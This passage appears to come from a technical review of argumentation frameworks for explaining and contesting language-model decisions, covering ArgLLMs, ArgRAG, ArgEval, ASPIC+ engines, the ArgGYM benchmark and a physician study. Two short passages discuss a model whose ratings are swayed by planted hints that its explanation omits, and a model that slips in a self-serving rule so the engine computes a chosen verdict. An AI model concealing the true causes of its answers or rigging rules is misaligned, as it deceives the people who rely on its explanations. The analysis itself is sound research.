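A payroll file shows the applicant working in March, which provides a new argument, with strength 0.5, against the attacker. The attacker's strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. This resembles reinstatement but is only partial, because the attacker keeps half its strength and still counts against the claim.

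DF-QuAD counts a reworded objection as a separate attacker, so a model that repeats itself can change the verdict. If it wrote the March objection twice in different words, each with strength 0.6, then A would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Without the payroll file, the claim would fall to 0.48 and the verdict would become "false" without any new objection. ArgLLMs avoid this by allowing only one attacker and one supporter per argument, but later systems allow more.

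### Accuracy on three sets of claims

Freedman and colleagues turned three existing question sets into claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim tests reasoning strategy, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The tests used 500 claims from each set, half of them true and half false, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the average results for seven models and the results for GPT-4o mini, which usually did best. The argument rows are for the three-argument version.

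| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, average | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Model's rating of the claim alone, average | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Arguments, with that rating as base score, average | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Arguments, with a base score of 0.5, average | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Model's rating of the claim alone, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 74% | 71% |
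| Arguments, with that rating as base score, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 74% | 71% |
| Arguments, with a base score of 0.5, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain-of-thought prompting. This is fair for the version that uses the model's rating of the claim as the base score, but that rating is nearly as accurate without any arguments. With a neutral base score, where the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops by several points. The pattern is the same for the larger GPT-4o, which was tested only on MedClaim. Its accuracy was 85 percent with chain of thought, 82 percent with its rating alone, 83 percent with the rating and arguments, and 74 percent with a neutral base score and arguments. Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference.

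This matters for the explanation as well as for accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporter has strength 0.85, the attacker 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim would have reached only 0.575, so the model must have given it a base score of about 0.71, and the verdict would have been "true" without any arguments. The attacker, which begins "Without access to precise historical records", also reads more like a disclaimer than an objection, yet the model rated its strength at 0.70.

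All these models are old now, and newer ones may write and rate arguments better. Researchers would still need to check, for each model, whether the arguments add anything to the model's own rating.

### Arguments from retrieved documents

ArgLLMs draw on what a model learned in training, so a reader has no source to check. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses retrieved passages as the arguments. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model along with the question.

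ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages for a claim, and a language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The program drops the irrelevant passages. The model then looks for pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and the program links each pair in both directions. Every argument has an initial strength of 0.5, so the model doesn't have to rate any of them. If no relevant passages remain, the program asks the model for a verdict without any documents.

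ArgRAG uses a different formula from DF-QuAD, the quadratic energy semantics. Let E be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, and let h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. An argument with base score b has the strength

b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E).

Because passages can attack or support each other in circles, the program updates all the strengths repeatedly until they settle.

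Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of public health claims checked against Wikipedia, and on RAGuard, a set of claims by US presidential candidates. The evidence for RAGuard comes from Reddit discussions and includes a lot of misinformation. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten passages:

| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Standard RAG | 67.0% | 71.6% |
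| RAG with chain of thought | 64.7% | 71.9% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Retrieved passages made ordinary retrieval methods worse, probably because bad passages easily changed the model's answers. ArgRAG was the only retrieval method that beat the model without documents in every setting. Part of its lead might come from using the model's own answer when every passage is irrelevant, which the other retrieval methods did not do. Giving them the same fallback would show how much the graph contributes. In a separate comparison, a graph without links between passages beat the model alone, and adding those links improved accuracy further, especially on RAGuard.

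An ArgRAG explanation is also easier to check than an ArgLLM's, because most people can judge whether a passage contradicts a claim without knowing how a language model works. The equal base scores are less satisfying, since a Reddit comment starts with the same weight as a clinical trial. Zhu and colleagues tried using the search program's relevance scores instead, but accuracy fell. They let the user adjust the weights. In their example, two passages support a claim and one contradicts it. A user who knows the underlying studies lowers one supporter's base score to 0.1 and raises the attacker's to 0.9. The supporters settle at 0.09 and 0.5 and the attacker at 0.89, so E is −0.30. The claim drops to 0.46, so the program now rejects it.

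### One graph for many patients

That correction applies to one claim, so if the same poor study appears for the next claim, the user has to lower its score again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, which builds general graphs in advance and reuses them for every case. They tested it on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

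A language model first read the relevant parts of four clinical guidelines and listed the treatments they mention. Dejl and colleagues kept nine common ones, including surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and the drug temozolomide. The model then wrote arguments for and against each treatment, gave each argument a base score, and stated when the argument applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a brain region essential for functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard 100-point scale of daily functioning.

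A language model extracts the facts needed to check these conditions, such as age and tumour location, from a patient's description. An ordinary program removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments attached to it. DF-QuAD then scores each treatment.

The test used 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of daily functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Rules reviewed by an oncologist determined whether each treatment was recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels. Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval with asking the model directly and with a version of ArgLLMs that builds new graphs for each patient. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to the share of labels matched, and a ranking score of 1 means the treatments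 were ordered perfectly.

| Model and method | Labels matched | Ranking score | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, asked directly | 87.8% | 0.958 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, new graphs per patient, best of 4 | 86.8% | 0.963 | 19.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval, best of 8 | 84.9% | 0.942 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval, worst of 8 | 44.3% | 0.929 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, asked directly | 86.3% | 0.953 | 5.4 |
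| Qwen3-30B, new graphs per patient, best of 4 | 86.2% | 0.974 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval, best of 8 | 88.2% | 0.977 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval, worst of 8 | 62.8% | 0.896 | 1.4 |

ArgEval is much cheaper because it only has to extract a few facts for each new patient. The figures include the cost of building the general graphs but not the cost of listing the treatments, a step all the methods shared. The saving would grow with more patients.

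Its accuracy is harder to rely on. The eight versions differ in the depth of the graph, whether the model rates the treatment itself, and whether it gets a template of questions to guide its arguments. The settings that matched 88.2 percent of labels with Qwen3-30B matched only 70.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b. A hospital without labelled cases could not tell which settings work. Dejl and colleagues think accuracy varies because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

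The measure is also lenient because its ranges overlap. A score between 0.5 and 1 matches "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 matches "maybe", and one between 0 and 0.5 matches "not recommended". Any score from 0.25 to 0.75 matches at least two of the three labels. The overlap is meant to reflect uncertainty in medicine, but it lets a program match most labels by giving scores close to 0.5. The ranking score helps check for this.

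#### Correcting one patient's result

Dejl and colleagues tested whether one correction could help other patients. They chose a version of ArgEval with middling results, which used gpt-oss-20b and matched 80.1 percent of labels. For one patient, it correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, a higher dose and surgery, above temozolomide.

The graph for the higher dose contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on the lower dose, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers raised the attackers' base scores slightly and lowered the supporters' until the treatment scored just under 0.5. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model that extracted the facts had failed to detect that they apply to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions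 of two of the facts the model had to extract.

After these changes, ArgEval matched 87.8 percent of all the labels, about 250 more labels than before, and its ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. It did better than every other method that used gpt-oss-20b, although it matched only about three more labels than the model did when asked directly.

This is good evidence that a correction can carry over, but the gain might be smaller in a hospital than on this test set. A third of the 360 test patients have a tumour in the thalamus, so fixing that one mistake could help up to 120 of them. Real patients vary in many more ways. The people who made the correction had also built the system and knew where to look for mistakes.

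### Are these explanations faithful by construction?

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations from ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and ArgEval as "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues compare an ArgLLM to a decision tree, whose rules faithfully explain its output because the tree uses them to compute it.

An ArgLLM's last step is to compute a verdict from its graph, so the verdict always follows from the graph, and anyone with a calculator can check it. A chain of thought, by contrast, can list reasons for one answer and end with another.

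The comparison with a decision tree fails at the inputs. A tree for loans starts from facts that someone can look up, such as income, while an ArgLLM's graph starts from arguments and ratings that the language model produced. Nothing in the graph explains why the model wrote those arguments or chose 0.8 over 0.4. DF-QuAD doesn't use the text of the arguments, so the verdict would be the same if someone replaced every argument with nonsense and kept the numbers. The text affects the verdict only through the model's ratings, which the model produces as opaquely as any other answer.

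The planted hints from the start of this section could therefore affect the model's ratings here too. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor considers a claim false, and this leads the model to rate the attacking argument at 0.9 and the supporting argument at 0.4. With a neutral base score, the claim gets 0.25 and the verdict is "false". The graph correctly shows how 0.25 follows from the two ratings, but it omits the professor's opinion, the most important cause of the verdict. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include all the causally important factors, so the graph would not meet their standard.

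Even the wording of the prompts affects the results. Before their main experiments, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and rating arguments. When the model's own rating was used as the claim's base score, average accuracy ranged from 59.1 to 67.5 percent. Someone reading a graph can't tell whether a differently worded prompt would have reversed the verdict. The main experiments also used a setting that makes the model's output partly random, so a second run on the same claim could produce different arguments.

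Barez and colleagues also require the steps of an explanation to be causally relevant. Researchers could test whether the sentences meet this requirement by replacing an argument with its negation, asking the model to rate it again and checking whether the rating falls. If the model gives both versions 0.8, the rating isn't based on the argument's content.

The three systems differ in how much they leave unexplained. An ArgLLM relies on the model for the arguments, their ratings and often the claim's own base score, which may determine the verdict. ArgRAG takes its arguments from documents and uses no ratings. Unless ArgRAG falls back on the model's own answer, the model contributes only labels, which a reader can check against the text. ArgEval's arguments and base scores are set before the patient arrives, so a misleading remark in the patient's notes can't change them. It can affect the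 result only through the extracted facts, which a doctor can compare with the notes. ArgEval doesn't explain how the model weighed the guidelines when it built the graphs, but a hospital could have specialists review the nine graphs once, which it couldn't do if the model wrote new graphs for every patient.

### What contesting asks of the user

A user can reject a model's argument as false or irrelevant without knowing where it came from, just as a judge can reject a lawyer's argument without knowing why the lawyer chose it. Freedman and colleagues describe an ArgLLM that wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacker rated at 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that attacker could lower its rating to 0.5, which would change the verdict to "true". Someone who objects to a chain of thought can only write another prompt and hope that the model responds sensibly.

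Freedman and colleagues also prove two properties of DF-QuAD. Adding an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and neither does raising the base score of such an argument. Likewise, adding an argument against the claim or raising its base score never raises the claim's strength. The proof rules out movement in the wrong direction, but it doesn't guarantee that an intervention will have a measurable effect, as they describe it. In the deadlock described earlier, an attacker and a supporter of strength 1 hold the claim at its base score whatever the user adds. The quadratic energy formula satisfies stricter versions of both properties.

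A correction can also move the score without changing the verdict. Suppose the model gives a claim a base score of 0.9 and its supporter a strength of 0.8. A user who finds a decisive objection can raise the attacker to 1, but the claim's score falls only to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72, so the verdict is still "true". To reverse it, the user must also weaken the supporter to about 0.55 or lower the claim's base score. Lowering the base score amounts to telling the program that its answer is wrong rather than arguing against it.

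*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where people can try this. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider, add an attacker or supporter, upload a PDF for the model to draw on, or type an objection into a chat window for the program to place in the graph. The site generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users. Each argument can have up to four attackers and four supporters, so a full graph has 73 arguments including the claim, which is more than most people would read.

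The user has to turn a judgement into a number to set the sliders. A doctor may know that an argument is weak for older patients without knowing whether to score it 0.6 or 0.4, and the verdict can depend on the difference. The user must also know enough about the subject to recognise a false argument or notice that an important one is missing. A loan applicant could correct a mistake about their own job but probably couldn't judge an argument about default rates. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLMs with human users, and Dejl and colleagues suggest user studies for ArgEval.

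None of these systems checks whether the user is right. The formula treats a user's score the same way as the model's, so a user who confidently enters a wrong score can overturn a correct verdict. In an ArgLLM, the mistake affects only one claim, but in ArgEval it affects every later patient who meets the argument's condition. If a doctor weakened the case for high-dose radiotherapy because of one frail patient, the change could also lower the treatment's score for younger patients who need it. A hospital would therefore have to decide who may edit the shared graphs, and rerun a set of past cases after each edit to see which recommendations had changed.

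## Passing a language model's reasoning through a formal argument engine

An ArgLLM's verdict depends on the ratings a language model gives its own arguments, and readers can't look up whether a rating of 0.8 is correct. Some newer systems instead use the model to produce premises, rules and conflicts. A symbolic engine, a program that applies the definitions of Dung or ASPIC+ exactly, then works out which conclusions stand. This makes the model's part easier to check, because a reader can compare each rule with the text of the bank's policy.

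Unless the engine has a bug, its verdict is correct for the theory it receives. The verdict can still be wrong about the applicant if the language model misread a rule, left out an exception or reversed an attack.

### A puzzle with contradictory rules

In *BoardgameQA* (2023), Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues present a dataset for testing how language models reason when their information is contradictory and some of it takes priority. A made-up problem in a similar style might contain these lines:

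- The fox owns a violin and owes the badger money.
- R1: An animal that owns a musical instrument joins the parade.
- R2: An animal that owes the badger money does not join the parade.
- R3: If the fox joins the parade, the owl hides its map.
- R1 takes priority over R2.

The question is whether the owl hides its map. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ASPIC+*, divide this kind of work between a language model and an engine. As Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *ArgGYM*, the model grounds the rules and reasons with them, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. On the puzzle above, that would go as follows:

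1. Grounding: the model replaces "an animal" in R1 and R2 with "the fox". It also has to supply a fact that the text leaves out, which is that a violin is a musical instrument.
2. Reasoning: the model applies the rules. R1 gives an argument that the fox joins the parade, and R2 gives an argument that it doesn't. R3 extends the first argument to the conclusion that the owl hides its map.
3. Resolving conflicts: the arguments from R1 and R2 rebut each other. R1 has priority, so only its attack succeeds. Nothing defeats the argument about the owl, and the answer is yes.

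The engine's record also supplies the explanation. The owl hides its map because the fox joins the parade, and the fox's debt doesn't prevent this because R1 takes priority over R2. Without the priority, grounded semantics would leave the question undecided.

If the model omits the fact that a violin is an instrument, the engine can't build an argument for joining the parade. It then accepts that the fox stays away and has no argument that the owl hides anything. The engine has evaluated the theory correctly, but the theory doesn't match the puzzle.

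A formal argument engine doesn't become less reliable as arguments get longer, so if a system that combines one with a language model did worse on longer problems, the extra errors would probably come from the language model.

That share is large because the model both reads the rules and builds the arguments. If the engine built the arguments from the rules instead, the model would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

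Puzzles like this may no longer need an engine. Deveci and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, answered 92.8 percent of the full *BoardgameQA* test set correctly by itself. Accuracy on short puzzles is therefore a weak reason to add ASPIC+. A better reason is that ASPIC+ provides a record of which rule overrode which, and a person can dispute that record.

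### Repairing an explanation when the evidence changes

In LLM-ASPIC+, the engine helps produce the answer, whereas *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) starts from an explanation the model has already written. It represents the explanation as a Dung framework and checks it under grounded and preferred semantics. If new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, ARGUS looks for the smallest change that gives the main argument the status it should now have.

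Suppose a model explains a loan approval with the arguments from the first loan example. The entry about March (c) attacks the argument for approval (d), and a payroll file (a) refutes that entry. The bank then learns that the payroll file belongs to someone else with the same name, so d should no longer be accepted.

If each added or deleted item counts as one change, the smallest repair is to delete a, after which c defeats d. Adding an argument that the file belongs to someone else, together with its attack on a, takes two changes. Both repairs give the right verdict, but the applicant can learn what went wrong with the payroll file only from the second. The smallest repair can therefore be a poor explanation, and a developer might want to give deletions more weight than additions when measuring the size of a repair.

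Xiao and Li prove that their repairs satisfy adapted versions of the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions for changing beliefs rationally. They also show that the decision problem for finding a repair takes polynomial time under grounded semantics but is NP-complete under preferred and stable semantics.

The tests of ARGUS used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Compared with the strongest other method based on argumentation, ARGUS improved faithfulness by 10.3 percent and contestability by 14.5 percent. It also made fewer edits than any other method that makes repairs. The gains are relative, so an improvement of 10.3 percent would raise a score of 70 to about 77.

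Checking a self-explanation for consistency can't show that it is complete. If a model followed a planted hint but gave other reasons for its answer, those reasons could form a framework with no conflicts. The engine would accept them because the text it received doesn't mention the hint.

### Checking a panel of agents

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue that "we should treat models the way we treat humans" and require reasoning that someone can verify. They don't aim to show what happened inside the model, and they point out that nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's decision either. They add that society manages by judging the arguments people give.

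They apply this to risk assessment, where a panel of experts goes through what could go wrong with a system. Language models play the experts, typically five to eight of them. Each expert consists of one agent that proposes ideas and another that criticises them, while a coordinator decides who writes the next part of a shared report. The report then goes through four steps:

1. A version of GPT-4.1-mini, trained further for this task, extracts the individual claims.
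2. A much smaller classifier looks at pairs of claims and labels each pair as support, attack or neither.
3. The program adds facts from a file that the user supplies. A fact can attack a claim, but a claim can't attack a fact.
4. A solver searches for the largest admissible sets of claims, and the agents receive feedback that they can use to revise the report.

Suppose the report claims that the backup generator starts within ten seconds, but the user's file records that the generator has been out of service since May. That fact should attack the claim and so flag it as a likely error.

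The engine uses a relative of ASPIC+ called bipolar assumption-based argumentation, which has supports as well as attacks. Cakar and Kristensson rejected ASPIC+ because also having to distinguish between kinds of attack would have made the classifier's task much harder. As a result, the graph doesn't record whether an objection denies a claim or only the step that led to it. In the loan example, that distinction kept an error in the credit file from counting as proof that the applicant was a good risk.

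The published scores are for the first two steps. On student essays, the best extractor reached an F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly included words, of 94.44 out of 100. The best comparable earlier result was 5.7 points lower. The extractor's score was 86.97 when a claim counted only if its beginning and end were exactly right. On a collection of very short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 out of 1 for labelling pairs, and the small classifier that the system uses scored 0.79.

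These scores don't measure how well the system would check a risk assessment. About 40 percent of the pairs in the second test were unrelated, whereas nearly all pairs of claims in a long report are. A report with 60 claims has 3,540 ordered pairs. If 3,400 are unrelated and the classifier wrongly links 5 percent of them, the graph gains 170 false attacks and supports. Comparing only claims from nearby sections reduces the number of false links but misses contradictions between distant parts of the report.

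The check against facts depends on the same classifier. If the classifier labels the generator claim and the maintenance record as unrelated, the false claim survives, and the solver can't detect the missing attack. A claim also survives if the file contains no facts about it.

The comparison with people is a reasonable defence of justification, since an engineer can act on a sound argument whatever its source. But people who rely on a colleague's arguments can usually also question the colleague and check their record. An investigator who wants to know why the agents overlooked a risk would still need evidence about the models.

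### Could the model do the engine's job?

If a language model could apply ASPIC+ by itself, there would be no separate engine to maintain. Deveci and colleagues built ArgGYM to test whether models can do this. Its 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks in fifteen configurations of increasing structural richness, and are split evenly between last-link and weakest-link comparison and between elitist and democratic comparison.

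Most problems consist of rules about meaningless codes, so a model can't rely on common sense. In one example, the premise ko9 supports ls2, ls2 supports ik2, and another rule leads from gn5 to "not ls2". From these and other lines, the model has to label each of six claims as justified, overruled or undecided. The correct label for both ls2 and ik2 is undecided.

A program generates the problems and an ASPIC+ engine computes or checks the answers. To check the engine, Deveci and colleagues ran a second, independently written engine on 11,400 theories. Both engines gave every claim the same status.

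The evaluation covered 18 models, many at several levels of reasoning effort. An answer counts as a complete solution only if every part is correct. The table shows some of the models at their best settings.

| Model | All problems | Five simplest configurations | Five richest configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
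| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

The tests included OpenAI's two open-weight models but not its proprietary GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, so the top score is a lower limit on what current models can do. Reasoning effort also made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 61.5 percent of the problems at low effort, about 21 percentage points less than at high effort.

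#### Mostly right, but not completely

Models often got most of an answer right and still failed the problem. The next table covers the six tasks that ask for an analysis or a translation. The partial score gives credit for correct parts, and how it does so varies by task.

| Task | DeepSeek, complete | DeepSeek, partial score | Gemini 3.8 Flash, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a description into ASPIC+ | 67.5% | 91.5 | 99.2% |
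| List the steps that support a claim | 60.0% | 60.1 | 85.8% |
| Find out why a claim fails | 50.8% | 88.2 | 57.5% |
| Give the status of several claims | 34.2% | 89.7 | 61.7% |
| Apply a named semantics | 15.8% | 72.2 | 98.3% |
| Predict what an update changes | 46.7% | 83.0 | 86.7% |

Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 failed answers to these tasks from 20 combinations of model and setting, which included DeepSeek but not Gemini. Of these answers, 82.6 percent contained a false statement. Only six had the right content in the wrong layout, so better formatting would prevent very few of the failures.

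On the status task, models made more mistakes about claims that needed longer derivations, and most models were worse at claims whose correct status was "undecided". The number of claims they had to judge made little difference. Mistakes tended to cluster within problems, as one would expect if an early error affects every later conclusion that depends on it.

These weaknesses are a problem for explaining decisions. The whole chain has to be right, because one wrong status in the middle can reverse the reason given at the end. Undecided claims also matter, because a bank would want to know which applicants have conflicting evidence. An engine handles long chains and undecided claims as reliably as any others.

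Gemini solved 57.5 percent of the problems that involve finding out why a claim fails, at low, medium and high effort alike, while most of its other scores rose with effort. Its partial score on this task was also steady, at about 93. More thought should reduce careless mistakes, so the model may consistently misunderstand some part of the task, or the instructions may leave a convention unclear. Of the twelve tasks, this one is the closest to explaining a rejection, and even the best model tested failed more than two in five of the problems.

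Accuracy also varied with the ranking principle. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 percent of the last-link problems and 71.8 percent of the weakest-link ones. The two groups contained different problems, so the gap may not be due to the principle alone. DeepSeek did better under weakest-link on two tasks. A designer who wants a model to explain ASPIC+ results to users should at least test it with the principle the system uses.

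### Training a model on the engine's verdicts

An engine that can check answers can also help train a model. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on newly generated problems, rewarding it when the engine confirmed a complete solution and giving partial credit on four tasks. The share of 1,440 held-out problems that the model solved completely rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. The model also improved on configurations richer than any in its training, from 6.2 to 38.4 percent.

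Most of the gain came from the six tasks where a model must change a theory to produce a given result, for example by adding an argument that defeats a justified claim.

| Problems kept for testing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six tasks that change a theory | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six tasks that analyse or translate | 16.4% | 26.6% |

The trained model is therefore good at finding a change that works but still poor at working out what follows from a theory. Its skill at finding changes could help people contest decisions. For example, a refused applicant might ask what evidence would overturn the refusal, and the engine could check the model's suggestion before anyone acts on it.

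The same skill is a risk when the model also writes the theory. If a model can find a rule that makes a chosen conclusion win, it could add that rule to the translation, and the engine would compute the result without flagging the rule. ArgGYM doesn't test whether models do this. A bank could protect itself by accepting only rules that come with a quotation of the policy sentence they are based on.

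Training barely improved the model's defeasible reasoning in ordinary language. Accuracy on BoardgameQA rose by only 1.1 percentage points, from an already high level. Another benchmark, Belief-R, tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it. The model almost never did so, before or after training. An argument engine recomputes everything after each new premise, so it drops any conclusion that no longer follows.

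### How good is the translation?

The translation task is the part of ArgGYM most relevant to a system that combines a model with an engine. The model reads an English description of a theory and writes it as ASPIC+ premises, rules and preferences, which the engine then runs. A translation passes if every claim named in the original theory gets the correct status, even if the translated rules differ from the original rules.

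Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 119 of these 120 problems (99.2 percent). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 67.5 percent, and its pass rate fell from 85.0 percent in the simplest configurations to 52.5 percent in the richest. Its partial score did not fall and was still 93.1 in the richest group, so its translations were nearly right, but the remaining mistakes still changed the status of at least one claim.

Comparing this task with the status task gives a rough idea of which models an engine would help.

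| Model | Whole translation correct | Every status correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini and DeepSeek were much better at writing down a theory than at working out its consequences, so it makes sense to leave the second task to an engine. The smaller Qwen models were better at working out consequences than at writing theories, so they would often give an engine a faulty theory. The comparison is loose because the two tasks use different theories, and the status problems are already written as rules. A direct test would give models the same English descriptions with and without an engine.

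Real documents would be harder to translate than these descriptions. A program assembled the English sentences from templates, so each sentence corresponds to a definite part of the theory. The prompt also listed the correct statuses of some claims, which a model could use to check its work. A bank's policy has neither templated sentences nor a list of correct statuses. The police specialists who wrote fraud rules had the most trouble deciding where to attach the exceptions, and legal texts often don't specify this.

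#### Mistakes that the engine can't see

Among 2,005 failed translations from the 20 model settings, 631 contained lines that the scoring program couldn't read. A system could detect these at once and ask the model to try again. But 1,286 failures, or 64 percent, were readable theories that gave at least one wrong status, and an engine would run them like any others.

The loan example from the section on ASPIC+ shows how small such a mistake can be. The report of an error in the credit file undercut the step from a missed payment to high risk, and under elitist weakest-link comparison this overturned the refusal. If a model instead writes the rule as "error in the credit file ⇒ not high risk", the undercut becomes a rebuttal. If the bank ranks this rule below the one about missed payments, the attack fails and the refusal stands. The applicant then gets the wrong decision, even though the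 theory is well formed and the engine's calculation is correct.

Developers often ask a second language model to review the first one's work. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested one such reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 112 human-annotated argument graphs. They planted defects such as a missing field, a duplicate name or a circular chain of supports. The reviewer found nearly all of them, including 97 percent of the circular chains.

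The reviewer was less reliable on correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, and on 6.2 percent of them it changed its verdict when it saw the same graph again. It objected more often when a graph contained exceptions (13.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent without them), partly because it sometimes read a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it, the same kind of confusion as in the loan example. An ordinary program found every planted defect without false alarms, in about a millisecond compared with 2.8 seconds for the reviewer.

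Bąba and Chudziak propose checking an argument graph in layers. An ordinary program first checks the graph's structure and confirms that every statement occurs in the source text. An ASPIC+ solver then flags any graph whose main claim is defeated or undecided. A language model reviews only what these checks can't settle, and people handle the remaining cases. Bąba and Chudziak have tested the structural checks but not yet the solver.

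The solver's check suits essays better than decisions, because an essay's writer normally intends the main claim to survive, while an applicant's case for a loan may deserve to fail. A warning each time the case failed would push the translation towards approval. The structural checks would also miss the altered rule about the credit file, since the graph has no missing parts and its statements could all come from the policy.

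The remaining option is to compare each rule with its source, which is slow but feasible if the rules don't change with every applicant. A bank could have a model translate its policy into rules once, then have credit officers review the rules and run them on past cases with known outcomes. For each new applicant, the model would only have to extract facts, which the applicant could confirm on a screen, as users of the Dutch fraud tool do. If the model wrote new rules for every applicant, someone would have to review them each time, or a refused applicant might be the first person to read them.

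## How doctors and lay readers respond to argument-based explanations

Few of the teams that built these systems have tested their explanations on readers. The Dutch police experiments measured whether citizens trusted the advice, and the tests of the news classifier's graphs mostly asked people to match words and phrases to topics. Neither showed whether readers can follow a dispute in which one argument defeats another. Studies with doctors and volunteers give some idea of whether people find argument-based explanations useful. Other experiments have tested whether people accept the arguments that are accepted under a given semantics.

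### Three ways to argue for a diagnosis

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) involved eight physicians from epilepsy departments at two German hospitals. The task was to determine whether a patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) or a psychogenic seizure, which can look like an epileptic one but has psychological causes.

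The diagnoses came from a Bayesian network, a model that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities. The researchers then applied two standard explanation methods. LIME picked out the features that most influenced a diagnosis, and a counterfactual method searched for changes to the patient's data that would have led to a different one. The researchers put these features into sentence templates to make three kinds of argument. The examples below, slightly shortened, are for a patient who had fainted.

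| Kind of argument | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Two features that support the diagnosis | The episodes happen only when the patient is standing or walking, and lying down can help, so this is very likely syncope |
| Counterfactual | Two changes that would lead to each alternative | With epileptic signals in the EEG and episodes that also began in other positions, an epileptic seizure would be most likely |
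| Exclusion | Two features that count against each alternative | There are no clear triggers and no epileptic signals in the EEG, so an epileptic seizure is unlikely |

Each doctor read ten real cases, gave a diagnosis and a short explanation of their own, and then saw the three arguments. They rated each argument from 1 to 5 on how comprehensible, plausible and complete it was, and on whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

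All three kinds of argument had a median comprehensibility rating above 3. The attribution arguments were rated highest for comprehensibility, for plausibility and overall. They were also the only kind to reach a moderate score for completeness, which surprised the researchers because the other two kinds also cover the alternative diagnoses. But most of the doctors gave all three kinds low scores when asked if they would use something similar with a colleague.

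The wording doesn't seem to be the reason. For the patient who had fainted, one doctor's own explanation was that the episodes occurred only while standing and walking and that sitting down helped, which is almost the same as the attribution argument. The doctors also often explained a diagnosis by ruling out the others, yet gave the exclusion arguments low ratings. In interviews, they said they didn't feel able to trust the explanations because they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same three kinds of argument for every case, however simple or difficult.

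One step may have favoured the attribution arguments. If LIME chose a feature that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature from the list. This probably made the arguments more plausible to doctors but less faithful to the model, since an argument could leave out the feature that had influenced the model most. A doctor could then not tell from the argument that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

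The doctors also needed little help. They all chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and their average confidence was 4.13 out of 5. Junior doctors with harder cases might value the explanations more, or prefer different ones.

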